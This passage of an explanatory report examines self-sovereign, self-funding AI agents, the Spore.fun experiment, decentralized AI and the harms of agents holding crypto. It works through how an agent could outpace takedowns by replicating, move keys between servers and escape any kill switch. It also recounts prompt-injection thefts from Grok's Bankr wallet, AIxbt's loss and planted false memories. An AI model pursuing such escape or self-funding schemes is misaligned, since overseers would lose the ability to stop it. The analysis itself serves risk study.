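| Alice's server, with the key in a file | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| TEE on Bob's server, and Alice can update the program | Alice, through an update | Alice | Bob, or whoever pays the rent |
| TEE on Bob's server, and nobody can update the program | Nobody, unless the TEE fails | Nobody, unless the TEE fails | Bob, or whoever pays the rent |
| TEEs on several owners' servers, and nobody can update the program | Nobody, unless a TEE fails | Nobody, unless a TEE fails | All the owners together, or whoever pays the rent |

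The reply holds for the first two powers if nobody can update the program and the hardware stays secure. It is much weaker for the third, because a TEE hides the program from Bob but doesn't force him to keep his server running. The agent can't avoid this by moving onto the blockchain, because running a large language model there is impractical.

Using several machines makes the agent harder to switch off but makes its money easier to steal. If five servers each have a copy of the key, breaking into any one of them is enough to take the money. Splitting the key so that three of the five must sign together would reduce this risk, although the owners of three servers could still combine to rob the agent, and losing three servers would freeze its money.

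The agent also relies on companies unconnected to the machine it runs on. Circle can freeze its USDC, X can suspend its account, and if it uses a model such as ChatGPT, the provider can cut it off. An agent could avoid these companies by holding ether, communicating elsewhere and running an open-weight model, but its income may depend on them, as Truth Terminal's donations depended on X.

Hu and colleagues call an agent autonomous if it pursues its goals without constant supervision, even if someone else could take control, and sovereign only if nobody can override it. By these definitions, an agent in a TEE on one rented server is autonomous but not sovereign. Allen and colleagues don't rule out that this could change. They warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents" and ask how anyone would detect and shut them down. Such an agent would have to rent a new machine before the old one shut down,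 move its key and memory there safely, and keep earning enough to pay for both.

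## AI agents that pay for their own running and make copies

In *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), Qu, Zhao and colleagues work out what an AI agent would need to pay its own running costs and keep finding new machines to run on. The four computer scientists, from the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, argue that the necessary parts already exist and that someone could combine them before long. They don't recommend building such agents, and say people should study the risks before someone does.

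### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues describe a self-sovereign agent as having four properties. It works without a person watching (operational independence). It earns and spends the money it needs without a fixed sponsor (resource autonomy). It can move or copy itself between machines, so no single party can easily shut it down (persistence). It changes its own methods when conditions change (adaptive capability). An agent can acquire these properties gradually, over four levels.

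| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its passwords |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold its own money and earn at least as much as it spends | The host closes the one server or account it runs on, however rich it is |
| 3. Replicating | Rent new machines and copy itself there, with its keys and memory | Takedowns outpace the copies, or its way of earning money stops working |
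| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also rewrite its own methods, test the changes and undo bad ones | No single company or administrator |

The levels measure an agent's independence, not its skill, so even a highly skilled coding agent is at level 1 if it runs on a company's account. Truth Terminal was also at level 1 because its operator controlled the wallet.

Even at level 4, Qu and colleagues consider only agents whose developer sets a lasting goal, such as "survive" or "earn money". They treat agents that rewrite their own goals as a separate and poorly understood problem.

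### Breaking even

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected income over some period, E[R], covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

The cloud item covers the server and storage, and retries are the computing that the agent wastes on failed attempts.

Suppose an agent writes product descriptions for online shops. It takes 20 jobs a week at $10 each, and a shop pays only if it likes the result. With invented but plausible costs, its week looks like this:

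| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Inference: one attempt at each job, at $4 | $80 |
| Tools: paid searches and other services | $20 |
| Cloud: a small rented server | $25 |
| Transactions: blockchain fees | $1 |
| Retries: a second attempt at five jobs | $20 |
| Total | $146 |

If the shops accept 16 descriptions in a week, the agent earns $160 and keeps $14 after costs. If they accept 14, it loses $6. It needs at least 15 accepted each week to cover its costs.

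An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money. If it has $30 in its wallet and the shops accept only 11 descriptions in a week, it loses $36 and can't pay all its bills. A person running the same business could borrow from a friend, but an agent without a sponsor needs a reserve, which it can build only from its $14 surpluses.

### Copies and takedowns

An agent with spare money can pay for a copy of itself on another machine. Qu and colleagues write the condition for level 3 as λ(spawn) > λ(takedown), meaning that new working copies must appear faster than hosts, platforms or authorities remove old ones. The group of copies then survives even if each copy is short-lived.

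If a copy costs $70 to set up, the agent in the example can save enough for one in five weeks, so it makes 0.2 copies a week. The number of copies grows if hosts take ten weeks on average to find and remove each one (a takedown rate of 0.1 a week), but eventually falls to zero if they take only four weeks (a rate of 0.25). Growth also stops if the copies all sell to the same shops, because the $14 weekly margin disappears once two copies have to share the work.

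A small family can die out by bad luck even when the condition holds. If copies appear and disappear independently at steady rates, the chance that one agent's family eventually dies out is the takedown rate divided by the spawn rate, or 50% in the growing case above. Starting with five agents lowers it to about 3%. Real takedowns would be less independent, because a cloud company that learns to recognize one copy can close all the others' accounts the same day.

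Who can stop the copies also depends on who gets their earnings. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. In the first, copies have independent wallets and keep everything they earn, and the developer has no control over them. In the second, copies share one wallet with the developer, who receives their earnings and can cut off their funds by emptying it. In the third, each copy has a private wallet but pays the developer a kind of tax whenever its balance passes a certain level. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first.

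### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and his team at the compute network Phala put some of these ideas into practice on December 25, 2024, when they launched Spore.fun, which they called a "Hunger Games for AI agents". *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied it as an experiment in artificial life, a field whose researchers build digital organisms and watch them evolve. Earlier organisms lived in closed simulations, where they adapted for a while and then stopped producing anything new. Spore.fun exposed its agents to real traders and social media.

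The rules went roughly like this:

1. A new agent issues its own token on Pump.fun, a site for launching tokens on the Solana blockchain, and promotes it on X.
2. It pays Phala for its computing out of the money its token brings in.
3. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent creates a child with its own wallet and token. The child inherits the parent's settings with random changes, for instance to how often it posts.
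4. If the token doesn't reach $500,000 in a set time, such as 14 days, the agent shuts itself down and any money left goes into a common fund.

The $500,000 is a market value, so an agent that attracted traders' attention could pass the test without ever having had that much money.

Hu and Rong followed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, of which 16,268 were replies to other people, and traced launches and trades on the blockchain. They also interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. The agents launched tokens, posted and reproduced as planned, for a while:

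| Generation | Agents | Average number of children |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (Adam and Eve) | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

A family shrinks once its members average fewer than one child each, which happened from the third generation on. By May 18, 2025, all 13 descendants were dead. The original agent was still running, with a token worth $1.1 million and $114,072 in its wallet. Hu and Rong don't report running costs, so we can't tell whether any agent met the break-even condition or how long the original agent's money would last. That money came from people who bought a token hoping to resell it, and Qu and colleagues consider reliance on such tokens a weakness of current self-funding agents.

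Trading bots did much of the early damage. They monitored the wallets that paid for new launches and bought a child agent's tokens in the same block they appeared in. Ordinary buyers got nothing, and the new agent lost the market it needed. Hu and Rong write that this wiped out the first generation, presumably meaning the first attempts to launch children, since the original agent survived.

The developers responded with a patch that spread the parent's money over seven candidate launches and kept the one the bots had touched least. Legitimate buyers complained because some had bought tokens that were about to be abandoned. A later version launched candidates in several stages, dropped any with suspicious early buying and announced the real one only afterward. These fixes worked better, but people wrote them, even though the experiment's rules required agents to fend for themselves.

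Each agent stored the replies it received and drew on them when writing new posts. Other users noticed this and sent an agent the same insult over and over until it began repeating the insult. An agent that runs a business and learns from its customers would have the same weakness and could lose money because of it.

Adam and Eve started with identical code but soon responded differently when a developer suggested adding community-proposed traits to their children. Adam posted that his line should have "no human-interaction features", while Eve welcomed the idea. Tong turned these responses into two sets of rules. Adam's descendants would face the market without protection from bots, while Eve's would accept human proposals and set aside fixed shares of their money for running costs and for their parent.

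Hu and Rong attribute the split to two weeks of different conversations stored in memory and call it a form of cultural speciation. They don't claim that either agent had intentions. A language model can give different answers to the same question even when its memory hasn't changed, so with only two agents there is no way to tell whether experience or chance caused the split. People also contributed to the split, since Tong turned a pair of posts into two economic systems.

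### Could the developers switch the agents off?

Hu and Rong have given incompatible accounts of whether developers can shut the agents down. In 2025 they wrote that the developers had a "kill switch" that could end any agent at will, but in their 2026 paper they say that even the original deployers could not terminate the agents, inspect them or seize their funds.

The 2025 account deserves more weight because it draws on interviews with the people who would have controlled the switch. It also goes against the study's own description of the agents as sovereign, so Hu and Rong had little reason to exaggerate it. The 2026 passage cites only the 2025 study and adds no new evidence.

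The 2026 description most likely reflects what a trusted execution environment is supposed to guarantee rather than what the developers could actually do. The two accounts could both be right if the switch were only the automatic shutdown for agents that missed the $500,000 target. Hu and Rong use the term that way in one place, but elsewhere in the 2025 study the developers use the switch on any agent they choose. The developers might also have given up the switch later, though neither paper mentions this.

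The patches support the same conclusion. A parent agent launches its own children, so to change how launches worked, the developers probably had to change code that a parent was running. If they could do that, they could also have obtained the keys, which casts doubt on the 2026 claims about inspection and funds too. The agents also ran on the network that their creators had built.

A published attestation showing that the agents' code had no update or stop function, along with evidence that independent owners ran the machines, would settle whether the developers could change or stop the agents. Even then, X could cut the agents off by suspending their accounts. In 2025 it capped accounts at 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number from users of its developer tools, and adopted a policy allowing it to suspend accounts it considered inauthentic. Agents that depended on publicity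 for income would probably have lost that income if they lost their accounts.

### What agents can earn from work

An agent that sells a useful service would have a sounder income than one that sells a token. Qu and colleagues mention one that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, according to its builder's LinkedIn post. They also cite the model maker MiniMax, which says its M2.5 model costs about a dollar an hour to run. At that rate, a week of nonstop work would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for everything else. This estimate combines one person's reported income with another company's costs because few tests measure both together.

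As evidence against self-funding, Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects such as animations, floor plans and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept it. Qu and colleagues give a success rate of 2.5%, and the original paper, *Remote Labor Index* (2025), reports that the best agents performed "near the floor".

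That figure is now out of date. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its successor, Fable 5.2, had reached 41.3% by November 10, and Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3%, according to the test's public ranking as reported in Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026).

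These rates can be used in the break-even condition, since expected income per attempt is the price multiplied by the chance of acceptance. Scale AI, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project price at $200. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* values all 240 projects at just over $140,000, an average of about $583. For costs, the Center for AI Safety set a spending limit of $50 per project in July, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5.

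| Model | Accepted | Expected income, $200 project | Expected income, $583 project | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (July) | 8.3% | $17 | $49 | $50 |
| Fable 5 (July) | 15.8% | $32 | $92 | $150 |
| Opus 5.5 (November) | 21.3% | $43 | $124 | $50, if unchanged |
| Fable 5.2 (November) | 41.3% | $83 | $241 | $150, if unchanged |

In July, an agent that spent up to its limit would have lost money at either price. In November, if the limits stayed the same, both newer models would lose money on median projects and make money on average ones. Someone who had Fable 5.2 attempt all 240 projects would collect about $58,000 and spend at most $36,000. This assumes that the models succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, which seems reasonable because the July models did no worse on work that had taken people longer.

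So computing costs no longer rule out a self-funding agent, as they seemed to in 2025. The table still makes self-funding look easier than it would be, because the agents in the test didn't have to find customers. Qu and colleagues describe the index as showing agents completing projects on the freelance site Upwork, but people had already been hired for those projects, and the agents received complete instructions and files. The test leaves out conversations with clients and jobs that last for months. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that such self-contained tasks can't show that AI could do a whole job. Epoch AI, where both work, also tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

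A freelancer whose clients reject 59% of the work will also struggle to find more. An agent could avoid this by submitting only its good results, but it would have to recognize which ones are good. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators, and the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans had accepted 6.3%. In one floor-plan project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom along with a crude, malformed 3D model. A human operator might have opened the model before sending it to the client.

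An agent that used an open-weight model to avoid being cut off would also lose some income, because it would succeed less often. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google own the five highest-scoring models in the November ranking.

### Can sceptics dismiss these agents?

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no fully self-sovereign agent and acknowledged that high costs were part of the reason. They argue that an agent needs only one profitable niche, or profitable periods with pauses in between, and that computing keeps getting cheaper. The freelance results since then support the point about niches. Cheaper computing helps less, because customers benefit from it too. If an agent can do a $200 job for $50, the client can rent the same model and do it for $50. Human businesses survive this kind of competition through reputation and contacts, which an anonymous program mostly lacks. Margins may last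 longest in work that lawful sellers avoid, and Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to earn money could drift into fraud or spam because they pay better.

Other sceptics expect cloud companies, platforms and governments to block such agents. Qu and colleagues answer that blocking will affect how many agents exist but not whether any do, because an agent can spread itself over several providers and countries. This is probably true, but their own condition for persistence depends on how many there are. Blockers can succeed without finding every copy if they remove copies faster than the others can pay for new ones. A platform can do this by cutting off the agents' income, without access to their servers. Blocking becomes much harder if the copies have many unrelated sources of income, which Spore.fun's agents did not.

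Qu and colleagues suggest that people might build an agent they can't control because it earns more reliably when no single platform can suspend it, and that some will release one simply as an experiment, as happened with Bitcoin. The profit motive leads to less independence than Qu and colleagues imply. Someone who wants the profits will choose a shared wallet or a tax on the copies, and either leaves a trail of payments to a person whom investigators might identify. An experimenter who wants nothing back would be harder to trace, but would have to supply the starting money and accept losing it.

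Qu and colleagues argue that a few agents could matter a lot even if they remain rare, and compare them to early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains. They are right that a few could matter, since one agent running a successful fraud could hurt thousands of people. But the comparisons don't show that self-funding agents will spread. Botnets grew because they ran on stolen computers and had almost no running costs, while Bitcoin lasted because thousands of people chose to run it and earned money from it. Unless it also used stolen computers, such an agent would have to pay for every machine it ran on.

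## What decentralization offers, and how far the benefits have appeared

People who build these agents and networks often see it as a strength that nobody can easily switch them off. They worry more about a handful of companies being able to read, change or withdraw the AI that everyone else relies on.

### The argument and who makes it

Li and colleagues argue that language models need so much data and computing that only a few very rich companies can build them. Smaller firms and independent researchers can't compete, the large companies gain influence over the rules that apply to them, and the public comes to depend on services it has no say in. They suggest that a blockchain could counter this concentration of power because it lets strangers pool data, hardware and money without a company in the middle.

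Supporters promise six benefits:

- Thousands of participants would share the power over AI that a few companies hold now.
- Nobody could cut off a user's access, because someone turned away by one host could go to another.
- Users could keep their data from the company that runs the model.
- Processors that now sit idle would do useful work, which should lower prices.
- People who contribute to a model would own part of it.
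- Operators couldn't secretly change the rules, because anyone can read a smart contract's code.

The argument holds even if the companies mean well, because they can still go bankrupt, raise their prices or receive orders from their governments.

The investor Barry Silbert, one of the best-known supporters of decentralized AI, says he wants to "open up the development and the access to AI" through Bittensor (Weiss, 2025, *Billionaire Barry Silbert says he hasn't been this excited*). He also stands to gain financially if others agree. According to Fortune (2024), his company, Digital Currency Group, and two other investors had together bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of TAO by April 2024. He has since founded Yuma, a company devoted to Bittensor. Grayscale, an investment firm he launched earlier, argues in *Bittensor on the Eve of the First Halving* that the need for decentralized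 alternatives grows with the AI industry. In the same document, Grayscale announces that it has filed for a trust that would let investors bet on TAO.

Silbert may be right, but his enthusiasm is weak evidence because he owns the token. Allen and colleagues are more useful on this question because they reject or qualify several of the industry's favorite claims, even though crypto companies help fund their research institute and one of the editors is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, a blockchain company.

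### What the builders say they want

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying decentralized agents, most of them developers or founders at blockchain companies. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers also analyzed 10 recorded talks and panels, whose speakers included Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

The main motive was a wish not to have to trust whoever runs the system. Some participants had more faith in machines than in people. One said that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do", and another that an agent holding its own keys wouldn't dump its tokens on investors. Others relied on the hardware. A developer argued that people can safely deposit money with an agent only if it runs in a TEE and proves each decision cryptographically. Still others distrusted centralized systems because a single company can edit or manipulate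 them.

The faith in machines is the hardest to defend. Hu and colleagues point out that language models make mistakes and can deceive. A developer can also instruct an agent to sell. The researchers add that "trustless" technology often just moves the trust to the code, the hardware or the people who govern it.

Several participants admitted that most agents are only partly decentralized. A manager at a decentralized finance company said that neither the models nor the logic connecting them is on a blockchain, and that the agents interact with people on centralized platforms. A game developer expected most current agents to fail if someone cut off their data feeds or access to outside software. A third participant's team considered itself legally responsible for its agent because it could decide whether the agent kept running, even though it hadn't issued the agent's token.

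The closest to an exception was an agent that ran entirely inside a TEE and whose developers could not access its email and Twitter accounts. But the developer who described it said that his company's system lets a key holder, a group of signers or a DAO control updates. He also said that his team had added a kill switch to Spore.fun.

Hu and colleagues found their participants through emails and personal referrals, so the sample is small and probably like-minded. The study shows how builders explain their work, but not whether users care about the same things. It also can't show how much the chance to sell tokens mattered to the builders, since people tend not to volunteer that motive.

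### June 2026: a government cuts off a leading model

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

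Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In response, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organizations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown.

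This is close to what supporters of decentralization had warned about. One letter took away a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and foreign customers had no say. TAO rose about 30% within 12 hours of Anthropic's announcement, according to a report by Exilist relayed by the crypto news site TokenPost. TokenPost also cites Grayscale's view that the episode showed why decentralized networks may be necessary. Exilist asks whether Bittensor can offer a workable alternative, but doesn't claim that it can match Anthropic's models.

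Bittensor had no model as capable as Fable. The largest model trained on it, Covenant-72B, performed about as well as a Meta model from 2023. That same week, according to The TAO Daily, a subnet called Score published a benchmark in which its 19-megabyte model beat GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on a test involving vehicles. That is impressive for such a small model, but a vehicle detector can't replace a model that writes software.

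Chutes, the Bittensor service that sells answers from hosted models, did offer something more general. Around that time it added GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But anyone with enough hardware could host GLM-5.2, so customers didn't need Bittensor to use it. An earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was available both through Chutes and as a free download from its developer, Moonshot, according to The TAO Daily's *Chutes Integrates Kimi K2 Thinking for Decentralized Inference*. For most people, the simplest replacement for Fable was Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which the order didn't affect.

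A closer open-weight rival, Moonshot's Kimi K3, appeared in mid-July, after Fable had returned. On Moonshot's benchmarks, K3 was generally ahead of Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but behind Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. If the restriction had lasted a month longer, customers could have switched to a model that was nearly as good as Fable 5 and that the US government could not have recalled.

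The dispute supports the case for open weights. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities that Fable had, and every model tested could also write the exploit code. The order removed one source of this ability, but others remained available.

American companies' use of Chinese AI services rose sharply in June, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. The restrictions don't fully explain the rise. Coinbase moved much of its work to GLM and Kimi because of rising fees, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already switching to cheaper Chinese models. By mid-July, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight. The evidence of a similar effect on Bittensor is the jump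 in the price of its token, TAO, which reflects traders' expectations rather than customers' use.

### What open weights provide and what a blockchain adds

The options open to Alice, an ordinary customer, show where the protection comes from.

| How Alice uses a model | Who can cut her off | Who can read her text | How she pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, from Anthropic | Anthropic, or a government that orders it to | Anthropic | Through an account, usually by card |
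| Open-weight model, ordinary host | The host, but she can switch to another | The host, unless it uses a TEE | Through an account, usually by card |
| Open-weight model, rented server on Akash | The host, but other owners can replace it within minutes | The host, unless it uses a TEE | From a crypto wallet |
| Open-weight model, her own computer | Nobody | Nobody | She buys the hardware and electricity |

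Most of the gain comes from moving from the first row to the second, which takes only open weights and more than one host. Akash adds faster replacement and a way to pay without a bank or an approved account. These could matter a great deal to someone under sanctions, or if a government ordered ordinary hosts to stop serving a model. The June 2026 order didn't test either situation, because it applied only to Anthropic's models. A blockchain's operators may also be able to halt activity on it, as Bittensor's did when they froze all transfers in 2024.

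The option in the last row gives Alice the most independence and uses no network, but it limits her to models that fit on her machine.

### Privacy and idle hardware

People who use a company's model have to trust the company with their data. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Phala instead runs Kimi models inside TEEs on graphics processors and provides signed receipts that customers can check. The privacy comes from the chip, and an ordinary cloud company can use the same kind.

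Li and colleagues credit blockchains with improving privacy by giving people control over their own data. But a public blockchain tends to reduce privacy because it shows every payment to everyone. This allowed Ling and colleagues to trace the money behind x402 payments, and a competitor could use the same record to see which services a company's agent buys.

Idle hardware is a reasonable choice for small jobs that can wait, such as summarizing documents overnight, although nobody has properly compared the costs. The case for it weakens as the best open-weight models grow. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. Holding them would take 59 of the gaming cards that Akash accepts from home users, before counting the memory needed for the text. A spare home computer can still run a small model, but the models that came closest to replacing Fable need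 a powerful server.

### Who holds the power, and who owns the model

Open weights let many more people run and alter a model, but do much less to spread the ability to create one. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) criticizes talk of "democratizing" AI, which usually means letting more businesses use the technology rather than giving communities control of it. The paper compares large models to nuclear power, which only powerful organizations can build and operate.

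For models at the leading edge, this still looks right. Decentralized training runs use thousands of times less computing than the largest company runs, so networks like Bittensor get their best general-purpose models from companies. If Z.ai and Moonshot stopped publishing their parameters, Chutes could keep the models it has but would have no newer versions to offer. Li and colleagues concede that using a blockchain doesn't guarantee decentralization, and their first proposal, government funding for open models, doesn't require a blockchain.

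Shared ownership has made even less progress, partly because it conflicts with openness. A share in a model is worth something if the owners can charge for its use, but anyone can run a published model without paying them. Long's proposal at Pluralis would solve this by ensuring that no one ever has a complete copy of the model. Covenant-72B and Teutonic-I were published in full, and their contributors earned tokens, whose price depends on demand for the subnet rather than on any legal claim to the model's income.

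Ownership could also mean a vote on how a model behaves. Allen and colleagues found that two projects exploring DAOs for AI, Modulus Labs and Giza, limit governance to technical settings and exclude the models themselves. The Collective Constitutional AI project, which involved Anthropic, was a more direct experiment. Members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model, and the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles. The voting didn't need a blockchain, but nothing obliged Anthropic to adopt the result, and AI companies have little incentive to give up control.

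In theory, a blockchain could enforce voters' decisions about how to train a model, which a company's promise can't do. Developers could lock up tokens and forfeit them unless they proved that they had trained the model as the voters decided. Nobody can yet produce such proofs for a large model at a reasonable cost.

### Rules that operators can't secretly change

A blockchain can make changes to a system's rules public even when a few people control those rules. Two of Bittensor's three keyholders can rewrite its rules, but the change would appear on a public record. OpenAI, by contrast, can alter ChatGPT's instructions without telling anyone. An interviewee in the study by Hu and colleagues described an agent that spends a group's money while every member can check the payments against the proposal they approved. An ordinary database could hold the same record, but its administrator could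 edit it.

The advantage is much smaller outside payments and votes. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists narrow uses for blockchains, such as programmable payments, lasting identities and auditable records, but states that they don't make agents trustworthy. If a blockchain entry lists a certain model as the source of an answer, that doesn't prove the model gave it, because the model ran outside the blockchain.

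A developer can also publish a fingerprint of an open-weight model on a blockchain, so that users can check whether their copy has been altered. This works, but other public logs can do much the same job, and browser makers already rely on such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. DeepGov, a project that uses AI "politicians" to help distribute funding, also relies on a conventional service for transparency. In a recorded talk that Hu and colleagues analyzed, its co-founder David Dao said that anyone can trace every edit to the agents' principles on GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

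None of these records shows how a model will behave. Allen and colleagues explain that even someone with all of a model's parameters has no generally effective way to find a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trainer planted and that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

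## Harms to users, investors and outsiders

If no company can block a payment, no company can reverse it either. Suppose Alice's agent should send a supplier $100 but sends $100,000. If the money is in a bank, the bank may question the payment, and can often reverse it because it knows who received the money. If the agent pays in ether, nobody checks the payment first, and Alice has to hope that the recipient returns the money.

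### Why crypto might make AI failures worse

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that this difference creates kinds of AI harm that don't arise when agents use ordinary money. In their example, an owner tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme on a smart contract. They name three things that make this worse than the same fraud run through a bank account:

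- Autonomy: no bank can refuse the payments or freeze the account, and the contract can go on taking victims' money after someone shuts the agent down.
- Anonymity: the contract leads back to an address without a name, so investigators may not find the agent or even learn that an agent was involved.
- Automaticity: a smart contract can pay a stranger as soon as a job is done, so an agent can recruit people who would never trust it. Marino and Juels fear that agents will offer bounties for crimes this way.

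They also worry about activity that looks harmless. An agent that makes money by trading can buy computing power and use it for something else, so they would classify access to crypto as a dangerous capability in itself, alongside abilities such as self-replication.

Marino and Juels concede that these barriers are incomplete. Exchanges often check identities when someone turns crypto into dollars, stablecoin issuers can freeze their coins, and investigators can follow payments on a public ledger. To the objection that people already commit these crimes on blockchains, Marino and Juels reply that agents work at a larger scale than people, make more unpredictable mistakes and may seek money as a step toward other goals.

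That answer shows that agents could cause more harm of this kind, but not that the harm is new. A pyramid scheme is just as hard to remove from a blockchain if a person put it there. The harm would be new if there were no person behind it to arrest, but Qu and colleagues knew of no fully self-sovereign agent in April 2026. Allen and colleagues warn about unstoppable agents and rogue smart contracts, but their survey isn't independent support, because Juels co-edited it.

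### Users whose agents lose their money

Most recorded incidents are more ordinary and involve an agent losing money it was supposed to look after. Bankr, a trading service, lets people trade by sending plain-language instructions to its bot on X, and creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had acquired a wallet this way.

In May 2026 an attacker tricked Grok into passing an order to Bankr's bot. The bot treated the order as coming from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion units of a small token called DRB. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* values the tokens at about $200,000, while BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts their value at the time near $174,000. According to BeInCrypto, about 80% of the money later came back, and Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the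 wallet.

Decentralization played a limited part, since companies ran both bots. It let Bankr open a wallet for Grok without a bank asking who would be responsible for it, and it made the transfer final. The theft was possible because one bot followed any instructions another bot wrote.

Two weeks later an attacker got into 14 other Bankr wallets. According to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, and three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000. The founder of the security firm SlowMist thought someone had again exploited the link between Grok and Bankr's bot. The entrepreneur Austen Allred, one of the victims, suspected stolen private keys, which would mean the AI had little to do with the theft. Bankr stopped all trading and transfers and promised to repay everyone, but a service without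 an operator would have had no one to do either.

Marino and Juels mention two other losses. The trading agent AIxbt sent about $100,000 in ether to an attacker after what they call a command injection attack. Another agent, Lobstar Wilde, tried to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000 by mistake. Marino and Juels say the mistake raised the price of SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, by 32%. This is implausible for a currency worth tens of billions of dollars, and the rise was probably in a much smaller token. In both cases the agent's software caused the loss and the blockchain made it hard to undo.

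An attacker can also plant a false memory that an agent acts on later. For example, Eve could tell Alice's agent in March that a supplier has a new payment address, and the agent might send money there in June. Users of Spore.fun did something similar when they taught an agent to repeat an insult. Theft by this method is plausible, but none of the thefts above is known to have involved a planted memory.

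### People who buy an agent's token

Token buyers can lose money even if the agent works properly. Suppose Eve launches an agent, issues a token for it and keeps 40% of the tokens. The agent attracts attention, buyers push up the price, and Eve sells her share. She then stops paying for the server, and the buyers are left with tokens that nobody wants.

From outside, this is hard to distinguish from an honest failure. Shen and colleagues found that 80 of the 275 tokens with a price in April 2025 had stopped trading by September 2026. Those 80 had been worth $236 million, while the tokens that kept trading lost about $6.3 billion in value. Holders therefore lost far more, at least on paper, from tokens that slowly declined than from tokens that disappeared.

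A closer sign of abandonment is a token that people still trade after its developers have stopped work. Of the 364 projects with both a token and public code, 50 had a token worth more than $1 million but no code updates in the previous 180 days. Another 87 had inactive code and a token worth less than $1 million. Some of these teams may be working in private, so the figures don't measure fraud.

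Sam Dare's $10 million sale when Covenant AI left Bittensor is better documented than any of these, though he sold subnet tokens rather than an agent's token. Decentralization contributes to this kind of loss because anyone can issue a token without the disclosures that a stock exchange requires. Decentralization also helped expose Dare's sale, because anyone could see it on the public ledger.

### Depositors in smart contracts

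Decentralized finance, or DeFi, uses smart contracts to do some of the work of banks and exchanges. The contracts often hold customers' money, so a mistake in the code can be very expensive. Moonwell, a lending service, automatically sells a borrower's collateral if its value falls too low. In February 2026, faulty pricing code drastically undervalued cbETH, a token backed by ether, so the contracts sold collateral whose real value had not fallen too low.

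A code error that mispriced collateral on the DeFi protocol Moonwell caused a loss of $1.78 million, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had co-written the code. A human developer could have made the same mistake, according to the OECD's monitor, whose summaries are AI-generated. A conventional lender could also have mispriced the collateral, but its staff might have stopped the sales or restored the accounts.

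Thieves can search for such mistakes. In November 2025 someone used a rounding error to take more than $120 million from Balancer, a trading service. Many contracts are unusually attractive targets for a thief with an AI that can read code, because their code is public, they hold the money themselves, and no employee has to approve a withdrawal.

### How well AI finds the flaws

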